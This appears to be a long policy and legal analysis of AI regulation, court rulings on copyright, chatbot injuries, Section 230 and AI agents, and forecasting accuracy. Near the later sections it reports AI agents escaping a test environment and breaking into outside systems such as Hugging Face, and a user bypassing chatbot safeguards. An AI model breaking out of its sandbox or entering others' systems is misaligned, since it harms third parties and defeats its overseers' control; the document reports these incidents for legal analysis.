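The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change.

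China is stricter in one respect, because since August 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many chatbots to the public. The review mostly covers political content, so it has more in common with China's control of the internet than with American debates about catastrophe. In both countries, the type of government predicted the rule better than harm or the number of users did, as it did for genetically modified crops.

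### Users, rivals and looser rules

The fourth prediction was that controls loosen when a technology has many lawful users and foreign suppliers. Nearly every development up to the middle of 2026 fit it. California and New York cut back their bills, Colorado replaced its law, Europe postponed part of its Act, and the order against Anthropic lasted only weeks. Anthropic complained in a statement that the government had recalled a product with hundreds of millions of users. Nobody could have made that argument about reactors in 1946, because they had no comparable user base.

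The number of users was not the only cause, however. The change of president better explains the end of Biden's reporting order, since ChatGPT was already popular when Biden signed the order. The pressure against Colorado's AI law came mostly from companies that would have had to comply with it.

Foreign competition comes up constantly in the American debate. At the September hearing, Republican Senator Joni Ernst argued, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause", and Democrat Gary Peters had a similar worry. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China, which restricts the internet heavily, would let AI agents operate without controls, and China's registration rules give him some support. In the 1990s, software companies could name the sales they were losing to foreign rivals because of American law, whereas the argument about China has so far concerned a loss that stricter rules might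 cause. It has mainly helped to prevent new controls, not remove old ones.

The prediction is right for 2024 to mid-2026. Since the breach, most new proposals have been stricter, even though AI has more users than ever. Steamboats in 1852 and cars in 1966 followed the same course, but in both cases Congress passed the stricter rules.

### Companies that ask for regulation

Few of the older industries publicly asked the government to restrain them because their product might cause a catastrophe. The biologists at Asilomar came closest, but they were researchers, and most had no product to sell. Reactor builders wanted protection from lawsuits, and the western steamboat owners who backed the 1852 Act wanted public money to pay for inspections.

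In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year preemption of state laws "too blunt" and asked Congress to require developers to disclose their tests and plans, according to Biometric Update, a trade news site. Even on the day the government shut down its best models, Anthropic repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute set out a fair process.

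A sceptic would say that large companies like licences because small rivals cannot afford them, and that they want a federal rule to escape fifty state ones. The record partly supports this view. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has also donated to a political fund that campaigns against strict state laws. Self-interest explains Anthropic's position less well, because the company publicly supported SB 53, which binds it, and opposed the preemption that many of its competitors wanted.

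AI companies' requests for regulation have not obviously made the law stricter. Congress has heard them since 2023 without acting, and the companies disagree about what they want. The Asilomar proposals were backed by grant conditions, whereas even a sincere request from an AI company has to get through Congress. The requests may matter more once a bill reaches the floor, because an industry that has called its own product dangerous will find it harder to deny the danger.

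### The scores

No US statute on frontier models has yet changed who pays for harm, so the American liability scores are all 2, the score for ordinary state law. In Europe, a revised directive makes clear that software is a product under product liability law, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. The score for the June 2026 order could be 4, because in practice it worked as a ban.

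| Technology and date | Control in advance | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|
| US frontier models, federal law, 2023 | 1: reports to the government | 2: ordinary state law |
| California frontier models, SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 2: safety plans, audits and shutdown | 2: state law, plus suits by the state |
| California frontier models, SB 53, 2025 | 1: disclosure and incident reports | 2: ordinary state law |
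| California companion chatbots, 2025 | 2: mandatory safety procedures | 2: state law, plus a right to sue |
| EU general-purpose models with systemic risk, 2025 | 2: mandatory testing and risk reduction | 2: product liability |
| Anthropic's two models, June 2026 | 3: licence for any foreign user | 2: ordinary state law |
| US exports of advanced AI chips to China, 2026 | 3: case-by-case licence | 2: ordinary state law |
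| US frontier models, federal law, December 2026 | 0: voluntary reviews | 2: ordinary state law |

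## How courts have treated AI

By early December 2026, courts had reached final decisions in very few of the important AI cases. Companies had settled several, and in most of the others a judge had ruled only on whether a claim could go ahead or whether to block something until trial. These rulings show which arguments judges take seriously, but later evidence or an appeal can still change the result.

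Two of the six predictions drawn from older technologies concern courts. The fifth is that courts excuse makers for wrongs their users commit independently, but not for the makers' own design choices or for encouraging misuse. The sixth is that courts seldom ban a technology. The fifth prediction is harder to apply to AI, because the harmful act may be the developer's, the user's, or that of a system that chose its own steps.

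### Copying books to train a model

A company that trains a language model on a book makes the copies itself. It downloads or scans the text, cleans it and loads it into memory before the model has any users. Sony and Cox won because their customers did the copying, so neither ruling protects a developer that copies books for training. The developer's main defence is fair use, which depends mostly on whether the copying serves a new purpose and how much it hurts the market for the book.

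Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the fair use defence in June 2025, two days apart. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative". He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of millions of printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million others from pirate sites, and he held that keeping those in a permanent library was not fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup noted that the case would have been different if they had.

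In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but thought that training without permission would be illegal "in many circumstances". He was concerned that a model can produce competing books so quickly that it dilutes the market for the books it was trained on. The 13 authors who sued lost because they offered almost no evidence of this. The film studios lost to Sony partly because they, too, offered too little evidence of market harm.

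Alsup dismissed the dilution argument by comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write. Chhabria replied that no child can turn out countless competing books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. Chhabria is right about the scale, but he did not fully answer the objection that copyright does not normally protect an author from competition by books that copy nothing from hers. It is also hard to show that training on any one book made much difference to the model.

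Neither ruling binds other judges, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each depended on its own evidence. The dispute over Anthropic's pirated library never reached a jury. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. A judge gave final approval in July 2026. Damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 per work, so Anthropic's worst case at trial was about $72 billion. The settlement shows what Anthropic would pay to avoid that risk, but not that a jury would have ruled against it. It also means no higher court will review Alsup's ruling on training.

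### The first appeal

The first American appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the developer, Ross Intelligence, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded by how well they answered it. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for the contractor's copying.

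The trial judge found that the memos followed 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable juror could deny the copying. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld his ruling that this was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used Westlaw's material for a very similar purpose, hoping to compete directly with Westlaw.

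The ruling covers only part of the lawsuit, and Ross's system was not generative, whereas chatbot developers can argue that their products serve a very different purpose from the novels used to train them. But developers also often argue that training is harmless if the outputs don't reproduce the originals. The court ruled against Ross even though its users saw only passages from public court opinions, never the headnotes. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect plaintiffs to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately.

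The largest of those cases is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing about a dozen combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Authors Guild and the New York Times brought the best known of them in 2023. Both sides asked Stein in September 2026 to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). News publishers, record companies and screenwriters' unions backed the plaintiffs, while libraries, technology trade groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation backed the defendants. OpenAI has quoted 20 supportive briefs, including one from the US government (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

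Rijo reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. At the usual minimum of $750 per work, losing on every work would cost OpenAI $8.1 billion, although many would probably be excluded over registration or ownership problems. Stein had not ruled by early November, when Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, described the law on AI training as unsettled.

The fifth prediction is partly right, since no court has treated training as something users do. But it does not help determine whether developers' own copying is lawful, which is the question that matters most to them.

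### What users ask a model to copy

The video recorder rule becomes relevant when a user asks a finished model for something. Suppose a user has an image generator draw a famous cartoon character and sells the picture on T-shirts. If the user counts as the person who copied the character, under Cox the AI company is liable only if it intended the infringement. In April 2025 Stein let newspapers pursue a claim that OpenAI was responsible for users' infringement because it knew about the infringement. That claim is now much weaker, because almost a year later the Supreme Court held in Cox that knowledge is not enough.

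Plaintiffs can avoid Cox by arguing that the company made the copy. Disney and Universal, which lost to Sony in 1984, sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, accusing it of copying their characters directly. That November, a Munich court accepted a similar argument against OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in answer to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the output, but the court held the company responsible, partly because the model had memorised the lyrics. This was a trial court's ruling, and German copyright law has no general fair use defence.

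The Munich court's reasoning about who does the copying is persuasive. A video recorder copies whatever programme its owner chooses to tape, whereas a chatbot that recites a song takes the words from its training, and the user supplies only a request. The more of the protected work the system provides, the less convincing it is to call the user the copier. American courts have not yet decided at what point the user stops being the copier.

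### Deaths and injuries

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app had caused the death.

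Conway decided that the app was a product under product liability law, so far as the harm came from its design and not from the ideas in the conversations. The Ninth Circuit drew almost the same line in the Snapchat case. One alleged design defect was the failure to check users' ages. Character Technologies had also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as speech, because the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech".

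In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Conway's order therefore remains an early ruling by one trial judge that no appeals court has reviewed.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards and using ChatGPT without his parents' consent. It also invoked Section 230.

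OpenAI's defence is essentially that the user misused the product. Under product liability law, a maker is usually still liable for harm from misuse it should have foreseen, and a distressed teenager ignoring the terms of use is easy to foresee. Causation is harder for the parents to prove, because OpenAI says their son had been suicidal for years. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict yet. The fifth prediction favours the parents if they can show that a design choice, and not just the subject of the conversations, contributed to his death.

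OpenAI has a stronger defence in lawsuits over shootings. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and in May 2026 the widow of one of them sued the company. She alleges that ChatGPT answered his questions about guns and about when the student union was busiest. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime because it had given factual answers that anyone could find on the internet and had not encouraged violence. Similar arguments won for Cox and for the gun manufacturers that Mexico sued. Florida's attorney general, who opened a criminal investigation, contended that a person who had given the same answers would face a murder charge.

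The gunman's decision to kill is a very clear example of a user's independent wrong. But ChatGPT answered his questions directly, whereas a gun manufacturer has no contact with its customers. OpenAI's knowledge of a particular user may therefore matter more than Cox's did, since Cox had only notices about internet connections. Families of victims have raised this issue over a shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the killer's account the previous June over violent content but had not told the police. Its staff had seen a specific warning about one person, so these families have a stronger case than the Florida widow if a court finds that OpenAI had a duty to report it.

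One injury case, over harm to a reputation, has ended in a judgment. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, faced accusations of embezzlement. The journalist soon found out this was untrue and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that, given ChatGPT's warnings, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that OpenAI had not been negligent, and that Walters had suffered no damage. The ruling fits an ordinary negligence standard, since the company had taken some care and nobody had lost anything. It gives little guidance on cases where a user believes a false answer and acts on it.

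### Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's words

No court appears to have ruled directly on whether Section 230 protects a company from liability for what its own chatbot writes. Character Technologies did not raise that defense when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit, and the Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on other grounds.

Section 230 protects a service only for information that someone else provided, and a chatbot composes its own answers. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 oral argument that AI-generated text would fall outside the immunity, and both sponsors of the 1996 law have taken the same view. The best argument on the other side is that a chatbot only rearranges what its users and training data supply. In 2016, a federal appeals court protected Google when its software cut up a web page into a search snippet that made a man appear to have committed a sex crime.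 But every word in that snippet came from one identifiable page. The argument might protect a chatbot that quotes a website, but it is much weaker for text the chatbot composes itself.

Companies' two main defences also conflict. A company that claims First Amendment protection for the output as its own speech will find it harder to argue that somebody else provided it. An appeals court used this reasoning against TikTok's recommendations in 2024. Character Technologies partly avoided the conflict by arguing that its users have a right to receive speech, whoever the speaker is.

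### Free speech and state AI laws

Daniel Bernstein in 1999 and Peter Junger in 2000 persuaded appeals courts that source code can be speech. No court appears to have extended this to AI model weights. Recent AI suits raise different free speech questions, mainly about what a state can make a company disclose and what it can stop a tool from producing.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law forced it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. In March a federal judge refused to block the law while the suit continued. He found that xAI had not identified specific trade secrets that the summary would expose, and he treated the summary as commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily than political or artistic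 speech.

The Minnesota law is much stricter. After users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, Minnesota barred companies from letting users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS Minnesota, reports that the state senate passed it unanimously and that only one House member did not support it. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue.

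xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, and called it an overbroad restriction on the content of speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. He found that xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed it and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He added that the balance of interests weighed "heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit appeals court put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, in a single sentence without reasons.

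Neither court has decided the free speech question. The Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated child pornography in 2002, but that ruling did not protect altered pictures of real children, because those can harm the children. Minnesota's law also concerns identifiable people, which should help the state. The law's weakness is that it covers general image tools as well as apps made for the purpose.

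Minnesota's legislature rejected the idea behind the fifth prediction by passing a law that makes a company responsible for images its users request. xAI blames the users. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI told the court its image tool has "rigorous protections" and that it has begun suing people who it says evaded them.

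### Who enters a computer when an AI agent does

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose AI assistant can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to identify the assistant in a way that would have let Amazon block it, so in November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a trial judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site.

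The court decided the appeal on how the product works. When a user asks for toilet paper, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and that "whoever" means a person.

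The judges found the question difficult at the hearing. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key that it then used to enter Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" But on 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" and that the user, not Perplexity, probably accessed Amazon's site. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use AI agents into criminals. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

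In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit ruled only on a temporary ban. It did not decide whether Perplexity might owe damages under other laws, so the ruling does not settle whether a maker is liable for what its users do. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' warning that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against its own customers.

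The result might change if the company's servers contacted the website, as they do for agents that run in the cloud. Eric Goldman, a law professor who hosts the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, expects courts to look closely at how much the provider does. He writes that past some undefined point, the law would treat the provider as the one acting. He compares this to a 2008 case about a service that stored television recordings on a cable company's servers. The court held that customers made the copies because they pressed the button.

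### When no user chose the act

In the older cases, a person always did the act in dispute. A viewer taped the film, a driver pressed the accelerator, and an engineer let the boiler run dry. An AI agent may get only a goal from its user and choose each step itself. If one of those steps is illegal, the user and the company can both truthfully say they didn't choose it.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during OpenAI's own test, with no customer involved. Anthropic then checked its records and found that its models had also broken into outside companies' systems during security tests. Some had prompts telling them they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to real computers. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic would be the users in these tests. But Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that lawyers generally think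 neither company broke the hacking law, partly because the law requires intent and no human decided to break in.

Techdirt compares this with the Morris worm, which disabled thousands of computers after a graduate student released it in 1988. A jury convicted him, and an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the access, not the damage. He had written the worm to get into other people's machines, whereas OpenAI thought its agents were in a sealed environment.

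Every rule that requires proof of intent, including the one in Cox, leaves a gap when a developer causes harm unintentionally. Negligence law leaves a smaller one. A court could apply it to Anthropic's configuration error, an ordinary sort of mistake, without any new theory. OpenAI's case is harder because its agents escaped through a software flaw that nobody had known about. But after July 2026 no developer can plausibly call such an escape unforeseeable, so the same defence will be weaker next time. In many American states, however, negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses, and the Hugging Face breach injured nobody.

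In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its website's chatbot, which had misinformed a grieving customer about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and made the airline pay about C$800. That ruling is final, but it covers a company using a chatbot on its own customers. It is less clear who is liable when one company makes the system and another uses it. In Mobley v. Workday, a job applicant says that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed him to sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used the software, because he alleged that it took part in deciding whom to reject. The judge has not decided whether the software discriminated.

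A verdict against Tesla suggests how juries may divide blame between a company and the user of its AI system. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through an intersection and killed a young woman beside the road. In August 2025 a jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. The driver's admitted carelessness reduced Tesla's share of the compensation but did not clear the company of liability.

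As the user does less, the user's share of the blame should shrink. Parliament has already applied this logic to cars. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, a company is responsible for how an approved self-driving car behaves, and the person in the driver's seat is not criminally responsible for how it drives. Courts could reach a similar result for AI agents by treating them like employees, since an employer pays for its workers' carelessness on the job even if the employer was careful. That would raise the liability score from 2 to 3.

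The seven older technologies give little evidence on whether courts will do this. The closest precedent may be the 1838 steamboat law, which presumed negligence after an explosion because victims could rarely prove what had happened on board. People harmed by an AI agent will face a similar problem, since the developer usually holds the records of what the agent did. But Congress wrote that presumption, and courts have rarely created one on their own for a new technology.

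### Whether courts have banned anything

No American court appears to have ordered a company to withdraw a frontier model. The closest any came was the order that kept Perplexity's assistant off Amazon, which did not stand on appeal. Anthropic had to destroy pirated files under its settlement but kept the models it had trained. In Minnesota, the legislature imposed a ban and an appeals court suspended it.

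The New York Times has asked Judge Stein to order the destruction of models that contain its articles. This remedy is possible, because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has made several companies delete models they built from improperly obtained data. But it is very unlikely here, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and damages or a licence fee would repair most of the harm. Lawsuits can also end a product without a court order. Ross closed in early 2021, more than five years before it lost its appeal, and blamed the cost of the litigation.

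### The marks and the scores

| Prediction | Mark | Firmest evidence from AI cases |
|---|---|---|
| Courts excuse makers for users' independent wrongs | Right so far on hacking law, undecided on violence | Amazon v. Perplexity: appeals court, temporary ban only |
| Courts do not excuse makers for their own design | Undecided, but leaning right | Garcia: early ruling, then settlement; Tesla: jury verdict |
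| Courts do not excuse makers for encouragement | Undecided | No ruling on a chatbot yet |
| Courts seldom ban a technology | Right so far | Several cases, none of them final on this point |
| Courts treat AI code as speech | Undecided | No ruling on model weights |

Copyright infringement requires no proof of fault, so a developer's liability for training would score 3 if training is not fair use and 0 if it is. The Minnesota scores describe the law as written, and that law could also score 4 for apps that exist only to make such images.

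| Technology and date | Control in advance | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Training on copyrighted works, US, 2026 | 0: none federally, disclosure in California | 0 or 3: depends on fair use |
| Users' infringing requests to AI models, US, 2026 | 0: none | 1: only on proof of intent |
| Injuries from chatbots, US, 2026 | 0: none federally | 2: negligence and product liability, largely untested |
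| AI agents entering other computers, US, 2026 | 0: none | 1: only on proof of intent under the hacking law |
| Minnesota image tools, August 2026 (on hold since October) | 2: mandatory safeguards | 3: makers pay for users' images |

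## How far such forecasts can be trusted

In experiments, people who systematically compared a conflict with past cases predicted its outcome better than people who relied on their own judgement, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Nobody appears to have run the same test on lawmaking. Forecasters of bills and court rulings usually start from how often similar outcomes have occurred, and even elaborate models improve on that less than one might hope.

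### Experiments with analogies

In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions in eight conflicts by choosing from three to six options. The conflicts included a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover attempt and a disguised version of a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007), a press release about a companion study, reports that experts using only their judgement were right 32 per cent of the time and undergraduates 29 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for random guesses.

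Neither experience nor confidence went with more accurate forecasts. Experts with less than five years' experience got 36 per cent right, against 29 per cent for the others. High-confidence forecasts were right 28 per cent of the time and low-confidence ones 41 per cent. The groups were small enough that these gaps could be due to chance.

Experts who used structured analogies supplied past cases and rated their similarity to the situation being forecast, and an administrator derived forecasts from these ratings. The forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of the time when the expert had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Collaboration between experts did not improve accuracy.

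The 60 per cent figure may overstate the method's accuracy. The experts who had two analogies were not chosen at random, so they may have known more, or the conflicts they predicted may have been more ordinary. With only eight conflicts, one that everybody got right could also raise the average by several points.

Role-playing produced more accurate forecasts than structured analogies did on average. Students acted out the parts of the people in a conflict, and their decision matched the real one 62 per cent of the time. According to INFORMS, role-playing reduced forecasting error by 47 per cent, and experts with two or more analogies reduced it by 39 per cent.

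Much of this does not carry over to lawmaking. Someone made a decision in each conflict, and the list of possible outcomes included the right one, whereas Congress usually does not act. The conflicts also had only a few parties, while a federal statute needs the approval of two chambers and normally a president's signature. The best forecasts from analogies came from people with direct experience of the earlier case, and nobody alive has direct experience of the steamboat laws. Role-playing might help predict the Senate's negotiation over preemption, which has a few parties with known demands, but it would not help predict whether an accident happens first.

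### Base rates, courts and language models

In *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model*, Nay (2017) predicted whether 68,863 bills introduced in Congress between 2001 and 2015 would become law, training each model only on data from earlier Congresses. Only 2,513 of the bills (3.6 per cent) became law, so predicting that every bill would fail would have been right 96 per cent of the time.

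Forecasters avoid this problem by giving probabilities and grading them with the Brier score. As *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains, this is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

In Nay's test, where lower scores are better, assigning every bill its chamber's past rate of enactment scored 0.035. The best model scored 0.029 using the information available when a bill was introduced, and 0.021 using the latest text and list of cosponsors. More than half of the model's improvement over the past rate therefore came from following bills through Congress. Bills can also change almost completely after they are introduced. One that began as about 30 pages on tsunami warnings became the 312-page 21st Century Cures Act.

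The base rate of enactment has fallen since. The 2023–24 Congress passed 274 laws (Daily Caller News Foundation, *Congress Passing Legislation At Historically Low Clip*) out of nearly 19,000 bills (Washington Examiner, *Current Congress on track to end as least productive*), or about 1.4 per cent. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) reports that the average number of laws per Congress fell from around 828 in the 1950s to 355 over the last five full Congresses, though laws have also grown longer.

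Large laws often include the text of other bills. The Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024) counted 36 Senate bills in the 2017–18 Congress that got past committee and then became law inside a larger package, and 102 in the 2021–22 Congress. The share of bills that pass on their own therefore understates the chance that an idea becomes law.

Court decisions have a much more balanced base rate. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, trained a model on features such as the court a case came from, the legal issue and each justice's past votes. It predicted 70.2 per cent of about 28,000 decisions from 1816 to 2015 correctly, using only information available before each one. Predicting whatever outcome the Court had reached most often in the previous ten terms was correct 67.5 per cent of the time. In recent years under Chief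 Justice John Roberts, the model has barely outperformed simple rules, if at all. The best players in a prediction game founded by one of the three researchers did somewhat better, reaching 75 per cent in a given year, according to Blackman (2014), in *The Next Evolution of SCOTUS Predictions*.

The ten-term rule worked better than one that used the Court's whole history. For most of that history the Court usually upheld the lower court, but in recent decades it has usually reversed. A forecaster who counted every case since 1791 would still predict that the Court will uphold. Forecasts of AI law that rely on evidence from 1838 face a similar risk, since old evidence may be worse than none if the institution has changed.

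*AIA Forecaster* describes an AI system whose accuracy on a general set of forecasting questions was indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with exceptional records at prediction. On AI policy, *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 99 bills, of which 38 had passed. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on passed bills and its accuracy on failed bills. A model given only the bill's text scored 0.80, while a rule based only on whether the bill was in the US Congress scored 0.86. Adding a dated list of earlier events raised the model's score to 0.89.

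A version combining several AI agents scored 0.96, but its models were trained after 64 per cent of the bills, so the results may have been in their training data. Le and colleagues mostly tested models that were old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. Still, a bill's legislature predicted its outcome better than its text did, which fits the split between Europe and the United States over genetically modified crops.

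### Public forecasts about AI law

Several websites combine forecasts from the public, either by averaging people's probabilities or by letting people trade on the outcome. Some of their questions about AI law now have answers.

In Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023), 43 forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that a licence would be required before 2026, and none was. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* asked whether Congress would pass a binding law on AI systems before 2026, and its last forecast was 1 per cent. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, but according to the question's background note, that law regulates the publishing of intimate images, not AI systems. In August 2026 it was still the only enacted law in Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

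Forecasters also did well on SB 1047, the strict Californian AI bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* shows a 26 per cent chance of the bill becoming law in one market and 23 per cent in another, which copied a Metaculus question. In *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, a forum discussion from before the veto, one commenter compared the market's figure with the governor's usual veto rate of 15 per cent. That rate was misleading because it covered all the bills sent to him, and most of them did not have some of the state's largest companies campaigning against them.

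Prediction markets did worse on California's follow-up bill, SB 53. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 51 per cent, and the bill became law that September. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* gave a 34 per cent chance to a federal law before 2026 that could stop a model's training or release, and no such law passed.

These six forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.08. Giving every question a probability of zero would have scored 0.17, with all of that error coming from SB 53. The public forecasts did better, but they were made at different times before the outcome, and the RAND figure was the last one before its question closed.

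Prediction markets with little trading can also be unreliable. Manifold's question about a national law, which had four traders, gave a 69 per cent chance of a law before 2029 but only 66 per cent before 2030. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any law in force before 2029 is also in force before 2030. Orrery's *The market moved* cites a Polymarket question that gave a US AI safety bill a 23 per cent chance of becoming law before 2027, based on only about $150 of trading.

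The public forecast closest to the worked example below is Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), on whether the government will be able, before 2028, to veto frontier AI deployment. The forecast was 10 per cent with 18 forecasters and the same with 72. The question opened in June 2025, so that figure may not reflect the Hugging Face breach a year later.

### Objections to predicting from history

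With about 28,000 cases, Katz and colleagues beat a simple rule by less than three percentage points, so a table of fifteen decisions is unlikely to show how lawmakers think. It can still justify a modest change to a base rate, and the worked forecast uses it only for that.

The choice of cases causes a larger error. The table mostly lists memorable decisions, so using its 73 per cent rate of binding control as the chance that Congress will regulate frontier AI would be like estimating the risk of flying from a list of famous crashes. The base rate has to come from another source, such as the record of all bills.

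Hindsight in coding old cases is harder to remove. Le and colleagues tried to give their models only evidence from before each decision. In a sample of 50 policies they checked, source quotations supported 289 of 320 recorded events, but the entries for 229 of those events cited analyses published after the date of the bill. An analyst who knows that a bill failed will tend to remember the events that explain the failure.

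No second coder has checked the scores and codes in this reference, and such a check would help. In the same study, two people independently judged whether a policy had helped an organisation, harmed it or done neither, and they agreed on 72 per cent of 90 cases. Disguising the cases, as Green and Armstrong did with the border dispute, would work for an obscure steamboat bill but not for the atomic bomb, which coders would recognise. The cleaner test is to code AI now and later compare the forecasts with what happens.

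People also choose analogies that support the policy they already want. Hatz's review of 43 works on AI and nuclear weapons shows how easy this is, because "the nuclear analogy" can refer to many different episodes. Some writers study the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts before 1945 to keep fission research secret. Others study the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control, the treaties that limited missiles, or the liability rules for power stations.

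Researchers also draw different conclusions from the same kind of history. One study in the review argues that nuclear inspections suggest AI treaties could be verified if inspectors concentrated on hardware, while others doubt that anyone could check software reliably. Both positions are reasonable, but neither can serve as a forecast until someone explains which nuclear episode AI resembles and why. Researchers have less freedom to choose the comparison if they fix the list of cases and factors before looking at AI, though they still have some when they write the list.

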